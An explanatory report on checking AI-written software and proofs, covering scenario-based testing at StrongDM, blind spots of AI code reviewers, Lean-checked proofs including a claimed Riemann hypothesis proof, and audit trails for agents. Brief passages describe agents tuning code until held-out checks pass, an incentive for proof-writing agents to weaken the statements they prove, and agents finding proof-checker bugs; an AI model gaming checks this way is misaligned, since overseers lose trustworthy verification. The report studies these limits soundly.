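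Much of StrongDM's software contains AI and can behave differently from one run to the next, so a language model judges many runs of the scenarios instead of giving each scenario a simple pass or fail. The team's "satisfaction" score is the share of these runs that would probably satisfy the user.

A single score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the judge accepts 970 of the 1,000 runs, for a score of 97%. The 30 failures could be spread across all 20 scenarios, or they could all come from the one that tests whether a dismissed employee loses access, which would then be failing 60% of the time.

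The judge's mistakes also affect the score. If 90% of runs are really satisfactory, and the judge accepts all of those and half of the rest, the score is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 95%.

StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack and the login service Okta, which limit how often a program can call them. The team therefore had agents build working copies of six services and ran thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies. According to Willison, the agents started from each service's public technical documentation. Taylor added that the team aimed to make the copies fully compatible with popular software libraries written for the real services. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* reports that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

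The scenarios are less independent than the comparison with held-back data suggests. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the held-out scenarios pass. Even without reading the scenarios, an agent working this way can produce code that suits them and little else. A second set of scenarios that never influenced the work would give a fairer score.

### What StrongDM has shown, and what outsiders objected to

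McCarthy reports no figures for defects, outages or security flaws. Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the copied services and a swarm of simulated users. The team has also published the source code of a program of about 32,000 lines and a detailed specification that other people can give to their own agents. This is good evidence that three people can produce a lot of working software this way, but it doesn't show how many faults the software has.

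Programmers raised several objections in *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's post. A former StrongDM customer would no longer recommend the company, saying its approach was no way to build a core security product. Another commenter pointed out that if the copy of a service is wrong, the test results will be too. Comparing the copy with the live service reduces that risk only for the behaviour compared, and the live service can change later. The same commenter doubted that testers would look for certain security holes without guidance from an engineer who understood the code. Other commenters asked for measurements.

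Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that using AI to judge AI-written software is circular, because the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it may have the same blind spots. It also asks who would be liable for an error in code that no person had seen. StrongDM could tell a customer that its software had exceeded the required satisfaction score, but no industry standard defines what score is good enough.

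Cost is another concern. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and hopes the methods will work for much less.

The security company Delinea (2026) completed its purchase of StrongDM on March 5. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a product that lets companies prove that a person authorised what an agent did, and they are marketing it to software factories, among others. By June, Taylor and Chauhan had left to found Software Dark Factories Inc, which helps other companies adopt the approach. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) describes a demonstration they gave that month. Its writer had thought the idea too good to be true, and said the session felt like watching "my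 idea of software engineering die". This suggests the demonstration was persuasive, but one observer's reaction doesn't show how many faults the software had.

Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) gives such a count for a smaller team. Its two members merged 31 pull requests in April and 931 in November. Urgent fixes to the live product peaked at eight in August, seven of them for defects. November had four, one of them for a defect. The team spends more on running its automatic checks than on AI. One urgent defect fix for 931 merged pull requests is a good record, but the count leaves out defects that nobody noticed or that could wait for an ordinary update.

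### Why an AI reviewer can miss what an AI author missed

Teams can also have an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer receives the changed lines, often with the rest of the codebase, and writes comments as a colleague would. New products keep appearing. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic had launched a set of reviewing agents.

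Zietsman argues that this kind of review is circular when there is no specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with its own idea of what the code should do. If the agent that wrote the code had the same idea, the reviewer will find nothing wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share c of the author's errors come from beliefs that the reviewer shares, so the reviewer never finds them. It finds each of the other errors with probability p on every pass, independently of earlier passes. After n passes it will have found this share of all the errors:

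(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If c is 30% and p is 80%, one pass finds 56% of the errors and three passes find 69%. No number of passes can find more than 70%. *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026), a programmer's essay, argues that teams can now run many review passes because each one costs so little. Extra passes help with the errors that the reviewer can recognise. For the others, the essay recommends using different models with different information, such as one that sees only the change and one that sees only the specification.

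Different models still often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Errors were more alike among larger and more accurate models. The analysis mostly used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't give a value of c for code review.

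Starting a new conversation for the review may help with a different problem, which is that models can fail to correct their own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open-source models often failed to correct errors in their own output, although they corrected identical errors in text presented as coming from elsewhere. None of these were reasoning models, so current coding agents may do better. But a new conversation can't correct a mistake about the refund rule if the model makes the same mistake again.

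### Planted bugs that depend on industry rules

Zietsman tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. The three experiments used five functions each, and the reviewers examined every function five times without a specification.

The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the comments. Zietsman then replaced the comments with neutral descriptions and repeated the reviews. Claude still found three of the bugs every time, and it found an error in a calculation of share ownership four times out of five. It never found the fifth bug, which used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known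 ones. In all five reviews, Claude raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

For the third experiment, Zietsman used reviewers from several companies. The table shows how many times out of five each one found the bug:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
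| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft bug swapped the reserve times for jets and piston planes. All five times, Claude asserted that the swapped values were the official ones. Using Gemini alongside Claude would have raised the number of bugs found from three to four. None of the reviewers knew the medical rule that a code for the cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

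These samples are very small. A reviewer with a 45% chance of finding a bug would still miss it five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5), so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model can never find it. Repeated runs also don't show how a model would do on other bugs, and only 15 were tested. Small clues affected the results too. When Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the problem in the gas function, Amazon Q's score fell from five to two.

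Zietsman also ran tests that caught all 15 bugs, but the tests' author knew where the bugs were, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary tests would catch. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be able to apply more of these published rules, but they still can't apply a company's unpublished refund policy unless someone supplies it.

AI reviewers also make the opposite mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports that five models, given code and a description of what it should do, often judged correct code to be wrong. According to Zietsman, asking the models to reason in more detail made this worse. Someone then has to investigate the false alarms, or an agent may try to fix code that was already right.

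### How AI and human reviewers compare on real changes

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026), a field study of GitHub projects, compared agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. They abandoned 34.9% of the AI-reviewed requests and 21.6% of the human-reviewed ones.

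This doesn't show that people review better, because they may choose to comment on changes they already want. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw should also lower the merge rate. Chowdhury and colleagues blame the gap partly on unhelpful comments. They counted a comment as useful if it raised an issue such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. In 59 of the 98 abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, no more than 30% of comments met that standard. But they didn't count useful comments on merged changes, which may have had just as many unhelpful ones.

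Developers seem to take less advice from AI reviewers than from human ones. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers' suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, though, since a busy developer can ignore good advice.

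*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (November 2026) compares what human and AI reviewers notice in the same instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, people caught a concern that the AI had missed. About 19% of the AI reviewers' comments were about formatting, compared with 3% of people's. A quarter of people's comments pointed out that something was missing, compared with 5% of the AI's.

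The paper then tested whether three AI reviewers, given the same changes and the full codebase, would raise 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed. The best reviewer raised 3.9% of them. That figure probably exaggerates the gap between AI and human reviewers, because the AI reviewers got credit only for raising the same concerns as people, not for finding real problems that people had missed. Instruction files also aren't program code, but they resemble specifications because people use both to state in words what they want, and a rule missing from a specification can go unnoticed through every later check.

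### A currency rule that nobody specified

Suppose the company tells an agent to convert each euro sale to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the sale, and to subtract each refund in the month the company pays it. Nobody says which rate to use for refunds.

In February, when a euro costs $1.10, customers buy goods for €40,000. They return all of them in March, when a euro costs $1.05. The agent converts the refunds at the March rate and subtracts $42,000. But the company's accountants cancel a sale at the rate they used to record it, so the pipeline should have subtracted $44,000. It reports March revenue of $403,000 instead of $401,000. Over the two months, the company has recorded $2,000 of revenue from goods that customers sent back.

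Every test passes. One checks that a €100 sale at $1.10 comes to $110, and another checks that a dollar refund on an earlier sale reduces the current month's total. The agent also wrote a test for euro refunds, which expects a €100 refund at $1.05 to reduce revenue by $105. The code passes this test because the agent made the same assumption when writing both. A test in which the rate never changed would pass under either rule.

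StrongDM's methods might not help either. A held-out scenario could describe a German customer who returns an order and a manager who expects to see the refund in March. An AI judge would find the refund there and pass the software. A perfect copy of the payment system would supply the right dates and amounts. An AI reviewer could compare the code with the specification and find no contradiction.

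Even the bank records could mislead the manager. If the company bought euros in March to pay the refunds, its bank statement would show $42,000, the same figure as the pipeline's.

An accountant could prevent the error by adding one sentence to the specification: "Convert a refund at the rate on the day of the original sale." An agent could then turn the sentence into a test in which the two rates differ. A careful AI reviewer might also notice the gap and ask which rate applies, but someone who knows the policy would have to answer. If the accountant wrote the wrong rule, a pipeline that followed it would still pass the tests.

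### Who reads the specification

When people stop reading the code, they have to decide in advance which cases matter and what the right answer is in each. At StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and what limits it must stay within. Someone also has to decide what satisfaction score is high enough, and whether a scenario about a dismissed employee's access may ever fail.

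Some judgments still require examining the code. Scenarios about current behaviour don't show whether the program will be easy to change next year, or whether it has a security hole that none of them tests for. Zietsman proposes using tests to check behaviour and AI reviewers mainly to examine the structure of the code, with a person deciding what to do about the reviewers' findings.

Moving decisions into a specification can let better-informed people check them. An accountant who doesn't know Python can still spot a mistake in a sentence about exchange rates. Martin, who no longer reads code, still writes the requirements and personally tries out the finished software. But Martin hasn't fully worked out how to keep requirements accurate at the speed agents work, and expects this to be the next bottleneck.

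Agents can also help write specifications. Zietsman cites a study at BMW by Fonseca and colleagues, in which AI turned written requests into test scenarios in less than five minutes. Practitioners said this often saved a full working day per feature. They had to check the scenarios instead of writing them, which still took careful reading, though of a shorter and plainer text.

A missing rule is hard to notice in any text. Panko estimated that people find almost none of the omissions in a spreadsheet's overall model, and omissions in a specification may be just as hard to find. The reviewers of instruction files pointed out many omissions, but nobody knows how many they overlooked. A programmer could read the whole revenue specification without wondering about the rate for refunds, so the company would need to show it to someone who had handled a euro refund.

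## Computer-checked proofs and what people must still read

A test checks a program on inputs that somebody chose, but a proof can cover every possible input. If a company could prove that its pipeline converts every refund at the right exchange rate, it wouldn't matter whether anyone had thought to test a month in which the rate changed. Experts used to need years to write such proofs for software. Agents now write them quickly, but the proofs are too long for anyone to read, so people depend on a computer to check them.

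### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. The mathematicians in the cases below used Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its author first needs a definition, that a number is even if it is twice some whole number. The statement is that if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The proof is short. If m = 2j and n = 2k, then

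m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k)

which is twice a whole number. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the author had written 2jk at the end, the kernel would have rejected the proof. Mistakes by whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or an AI, should therefore do no harm.

Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and the definitions. If the author had defined an even number as any multiple of 1, the kernel would still have accepted a proof, but the theorem would have been worthless. The reader also has to check the axioms, the assumptions Lean accepts without proof, because a dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and proofs usually need only three standard ones.

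The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For these it recommends Comparator, a tool that compares the theorem with a separate copy of the intended statement.

The kernel can have bugs too, and some could let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes AI agents as very effective at finding such bugs and links to two reports on them from August. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, since a mistake in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Claude wrote one, con-leche, and a proof that this kernel can't accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. Breitner, who supervised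 that work, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself existed only as Lean code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at 100 lines an hour, the rate Panko recommends for inspecting software, would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

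The next day, the Lean community certified that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria, taken from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published nine days earlier. The statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Computers could check all of these except the first.

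Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement by hand, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe its origin in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, a complex number s must have a real part of exactly 1/2 whenever it meets three conditions:

- the zeta function equals zero at s
- s is not one of the exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on
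- s is not 1

The third condition shows what a careful reader can contribute. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version left it out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the construction supplies an arbitrary one. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

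Alpöge's release proved five theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms. The names in those lines depend on many more definitions in Mathlib, so anyone who reads only the 24 lines relies on the people who checked the library. The statements about L-functions were also new and had not had the same years of scrutiny.

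The remaining checks were mechanical, and none involved a person reading the proof. The community put the Riemann statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, published the full exported proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Both mathematicians used Anthropic's own coding agent to run their checks, but they published the logs, and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the work.

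On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines. The rewritten proof passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. The two releases use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the definitions were equivalent. This leaves a small doubt about whether the old and new statements are identical, but not about whether each proof establishes its own statement.

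### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Mathematicians could be certain within a day that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but understanding the proof was taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with help from three AI models. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages and covered only the original zeta function. It reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims in ordinary mathematical language but didn't fully prove any of them. For the parts it didn't explain, it relied on the Lean code.

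Someone who only wants to use the result may not need the explanation, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem does. When people solved famous problems themselves, they normally had to understand the solution, so a solved problem was good evidence that somebody had learned something.

In September, before this proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that the companies' race to do so damages mathematics. They say mathematicians really want understanding, and they regard solutions as a stand-in for it. The shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide suggest that understanding can follow a solution, and that AI can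 help with it. But a company that wants to advertise a solved problem has less reason to pay for the work of understanding the solution.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they warn that translating mathematics into Lean as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

For 2027, STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submitted paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

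A proof checker can't replace this rule, because a valid proof is no evidence that its author understands it. The video is only moderate evidence of understanding, since an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Videos also take time to watch, and the public list had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 at earlier editions.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

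Mathematicians have discussed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Most specifications are much newer, and it is easy to leave something out of them.

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "For every input, the output is in order." A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof assistant would therefore accept a proof that the program is correct.

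The specification needs a second condition, that every number appears in the output exactly as many times as in the input. If x is the input list and f(x) the output, then for every number v:

count of v in f(x) = count of v in x

The table shows what several programs would do with the list 3, 1, 3, 2:

| Program | Output | In order? | Same numbers, same counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | empty list | Yes | No |
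| Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Sorts but drops duplicates | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No |
| Returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 3, 2 | No | Yes |
| Sorts correctly | 1, 2, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

Requiring a sorting program's output to be in order and the same length as the input would have ruled out the empty list, but not 1, 1, 1, 1. Requiring the output to be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input, including repeats, leaves only one possible output for a list of numbers. For a list of sales sorted by date, those two conditions still allow two sales from the same day to appear in either order. They also don't limit how long the program takes or prevent it from sending a copy of the list to someone else.

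An impossible assumption can make a specification just as empty. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The claim then has no cases to check, so Lean will accept a proof of it.

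Other mistakes come to light because they make the statement impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0 + 0 = 0, so this version is false. A completed proof is therefore some evidence that the statement has no mistake of this kind, but it doesn't help rule out mistakes that make the statement too easy to prove.

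That matters when the statement is too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The writer considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is the right one.

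AI makes it easy to produce specifications as well as proofs, but many of the specifications don't match what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Of these, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for software. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits from such doubts, but the figures come from other researchers.

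A reader can also be misled without any faulty statement. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

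In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this kind of proof to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which runs small test programs that feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

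Claude turned those tests into statements about all inputs up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of 239 test programs finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

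The proofs are written in Rocq, another proof assistant. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed. One could make libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, write past the end of its reserved memory.

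The project didn't need a separate specification for each library, because not crashing means much the same thing for all of them. For the same reason, the proofs don't show that a library's results are correct. A date library that gave every year 365 days could still satisfy the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as violations of implicit rules, which rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. In one case the project went further, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which already defined the correct behaviour.

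The proofs also don't cover functions that the 239 programs never call, larger inputs, or programs that do several things at once. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real machine might behave differently. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped verify a small operating system. The researchers found 11 bugs in the system and one in the RISC-V model they used.

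An independent experiment shows why it matters which code a proof covers. Ten agents had written a compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a researcher had Claude attack the library with 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

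People read very little of these proofs. The researchers didn't need to inspect the roughly 1.6 million lines of proof for the operating system's 6,657 lines of code. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), a project on processor design, agents wrote most of the proof, and people reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions after one major change. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues also let agents write the proofs in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), but kept control of the specifications.

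Claude's proofs are about compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler or even have the source code. Leip (2026) reports a similar proof for a program that runs on x86 processors, the kind in most office computers, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. If agents started writing binaries directly, as Musk predicts, people could still check them against a specification.

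### Which everyday work can have a proof

A proof can help with office work if someone can state in advance what makes the result right, using only information that the program has. Some examples:

| Work product | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| File converter | Converting a file and back loses nothing | Whether the new layout suits its users |
| Access system | A dismissed employee can't open any file | Whether staff recorded the dismissal |
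| Revenue pipeline | The total follows the written refund rule | Whether the rule and the sales data are right |
| Sales forecast | The arithmetic follows from the assumptions | Whether customers will buy |
| Memo on why sales rose | The figures match the sales records | Whether the explanation is true |

Exact financial rules are good candidates for computer-checked proof. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on a rule meant to ensure that accounts on a blockchain can pay their fees. The team found a mistake in the design while trying to prove it correct, before anyone had written the software. The first proof covered only a mathematical model of the rule. The team later proved that the real code was equivalent to the model, which matters because an agent can leave out a case when it translates code into a model.

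For the revenue pipeline, the company could start by proving that every sale counts in exactly one month. But the proof would hold even if the time zone were set wrong, because a sale from the last hour of March would move into April without being lost or duplicated. So the specification would have to name the time zone. It could also include the accountant's rule that refunds use the exchange rate from the day of the original sale, and a proof would then cover every possible pair of rates.

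However, the accountant probably can't read Lean. Someone would have to translate the formal rule into English for approval and check that the two versions match. An AI translator could correct or omit something without flagging it. Mathematicians share the definitions in Mathlib, but the company would also have to write its own definitions of a sale, a refund and a month.

Even programmers who like proofs use them sparingly in everyday software. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site, with a database and web pages, written in Lean. The developer proved only a few of the site's properties, calls most of the work plain engineering, and relied on ordinary tests to show that the site worked.

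## What audit trails record and whether anyone reads them

People need an audit trail to explain a wrong figure. A proof that the pipeline applies the written refund rule to every possible input wouldn't show which exchange rates the pipeline received on the night of the March run, or who had asked for that rule.

### The parts of an audit trail

An audit trail contains only the events that someone decided in advance to record. The pipeline's three-line log, for example, leaves out the exchange rates.

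An audit trail also needs to identify who or what caused each event. A username can identify a person, but an agent's action may involve a model, the person who started the agent and the account whose permissions it used. If the agent works through an employee's account, the trail may name only the employee. Duma and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared agent-written and human-written changes on GitHub. They had to remove 1,044 pull requests from the human group because bots or AI agents had made them. They found these by searching account names for "[bot]" and descriptions for the names of AI tools, so an agent's change with neither clue would have stayed in the human group.

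The audit trail has to link each result to the inputs and instructions behind it. Appel, who works on how teams organise their operations, passes on a list of questions for any workflow, including "Who did what, and why?" Ordinary logs record who did what much better than why, because a program can log its own actions automatically but has no access to the reasons unless someone writes them down.

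Finally, the record has to last and be searchable. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor who questions the March figure the following January will have no logs to check. Some laws set minimum retention periods. Even a complete record is of little use if nobody can trace a number in the database to the run that produced it, so the pipeline should store each run's identifier next to its result.

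### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who made a mistake may want to edit the log. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing one thing after the other.

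Real codes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose H takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The log has three entries: 654 (sales read), 403 (revenue in thousands of dollars), and 001 (rows written). The chain starts from 00.

- 00654 leaves a remainder of 72, so h_1 = 72.
- 72403 leaves 41, so h_2 = 41.
- 41001 leaves 67, so h_3 = 67.

The company gives the last code, 67, to its auditor. If an employee later changes the log, the auditor can recompute the chain and compare:

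| What happened | Final code | Does the auditor notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | 67 | Nothing to notice |
| Someone changed 403 to 401 | 07 | Yes |
| Someone deleted the second entry | 27 | Yes |
| Someone swapped the last two entries | 49 | Yes |
| Someone deleted the last entry | 41 | Yes |
| Someone edited the exchange rates and the system never logged it | 67 | No |

The auditor's copy matters because whoever controls the log can change an entry and recompute all the later codes. The altered chain would be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old code would know that it used to end in 67.

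The toy function also makes undetected changes too easy. Changing 403 to 500 gives the same remainder, so the final code would still be 67. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256, a widely used hash function whose codes are 256 bits long.

A hash function can't help with the last row of the table, because the chain protects only the entries someone put into it, whether they are true or false. Most of the agent-written changes that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded review, and even a perfectly preserved history can't show how many of those changes anyone had read.

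Git, the system that stores most codebases, already works much like a hash chain. It identifies each saved version by a hash that covers its contents and the identifier of the version before it, so anyone with an older copy can tell if someone has rewritten the history. But the author's name on each version is text that the author's computer supplies, and the hash doesn't verify that it's correct.

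### Tracing one wrong figure

Suppose an accountant discovers the currency error described earlier, in which the pipeline converted €40,000 of refunds at the March rate instead of the February one and reported $403,000 instead of $401,000. To explain the figure, the company would need these entries:

| Entry | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The request gave a rate for sales but none for refunds |
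| Agent's session | Which model worked on it, who started it, and where it chose the March rate |
| Code change | Which version introduced the rule and who approved it |
| Run | When the pipeline ran, under which account, with which version of the code |
| Inputs | The sales and refunds as they stood that night |
| Exchange rates | $1.05 for the refunds, with the source |
| Calculation | €40,000 × 1.05 = $42,000 |
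| Output | $403,000, with the run's identifier |
| Release | Who sent the figure to the board, and when |

The accountant would work backwards from the output. The run's identifier leads to the calculation, where $42,000 should have been $44,000, and the code version leads to the session and the instruction. The company would learn that the agent had filled a gap in the request rather than disobeyed it, which affects who should answer for the error and what to fix.

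The entry for inputs is the easiest to get wrong. If staff correct old sales in the sales system, rerunning the pipeline in June could give a different total for March, and nobody could reproduce the original. The company could save space by storing only a hash of the inputs, which would show that the data had changed since the run, but the accountant couldn't recover the old data from it.

Nothing in this trail marks the figure as wrong. The pipeline ran as coded, so every entry records a success. The entries became useful only after the accountant doubted the figure.

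### Recording how agents write code

A codebase's history normally includes the finished change but not the instructions a person gave the agent, the files the agent read or the commands it ran. Coding agents usually save these details in a record of the session, but often on the developer's own computer, where colleagues can't see it and it may disappear after a few weeks.

Some companies want to keep records of agents' sessions with the code. Entire, a startup founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, released a tool called Checkpoints in early 2026. It saves the prompts and transcript of an agent's session and links them to the version of the code the session produced. An engineer who finds a faulty refund rule could look up what the agent had been asked to do.

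Other projects only mark which work came from AI. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to the changes it saves. The Linux kernel's guidelines ask contributors to name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line, and only a person may add the line that certifies the right to submit the code. Agent Trace, a format that the makers of the coding tool Cursor proposed in January, records whether a person, an AI or both wrote each range of lines, and can link to the conversation that produced the code. If a company uses several agents, a shared format would let an investigator trace all their work the same way.

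Such marks exist only if the tool adds them and nobody removes them, and a developer who pastes in code from a chat window may leave no mark at all. The marks also become less informative as agents write more of the code. In OpenAI's million-line codebase, labeling a line as AI-written would not distinguish it from any other line.

There seem to be no published measurements of how many teams store sessions, how often anyone opens one, or whether stored sessions help people find faults faster. The nearest evidence is the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, in which some reviewers used the prompt shown next to the code. But a prompt takes seconds to read, while a session can be far longer than the change it produced. Sessions may also contain passwords or customers' data, so companies have a reason not to share them widely.

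### What the flash crash took to reconstruct

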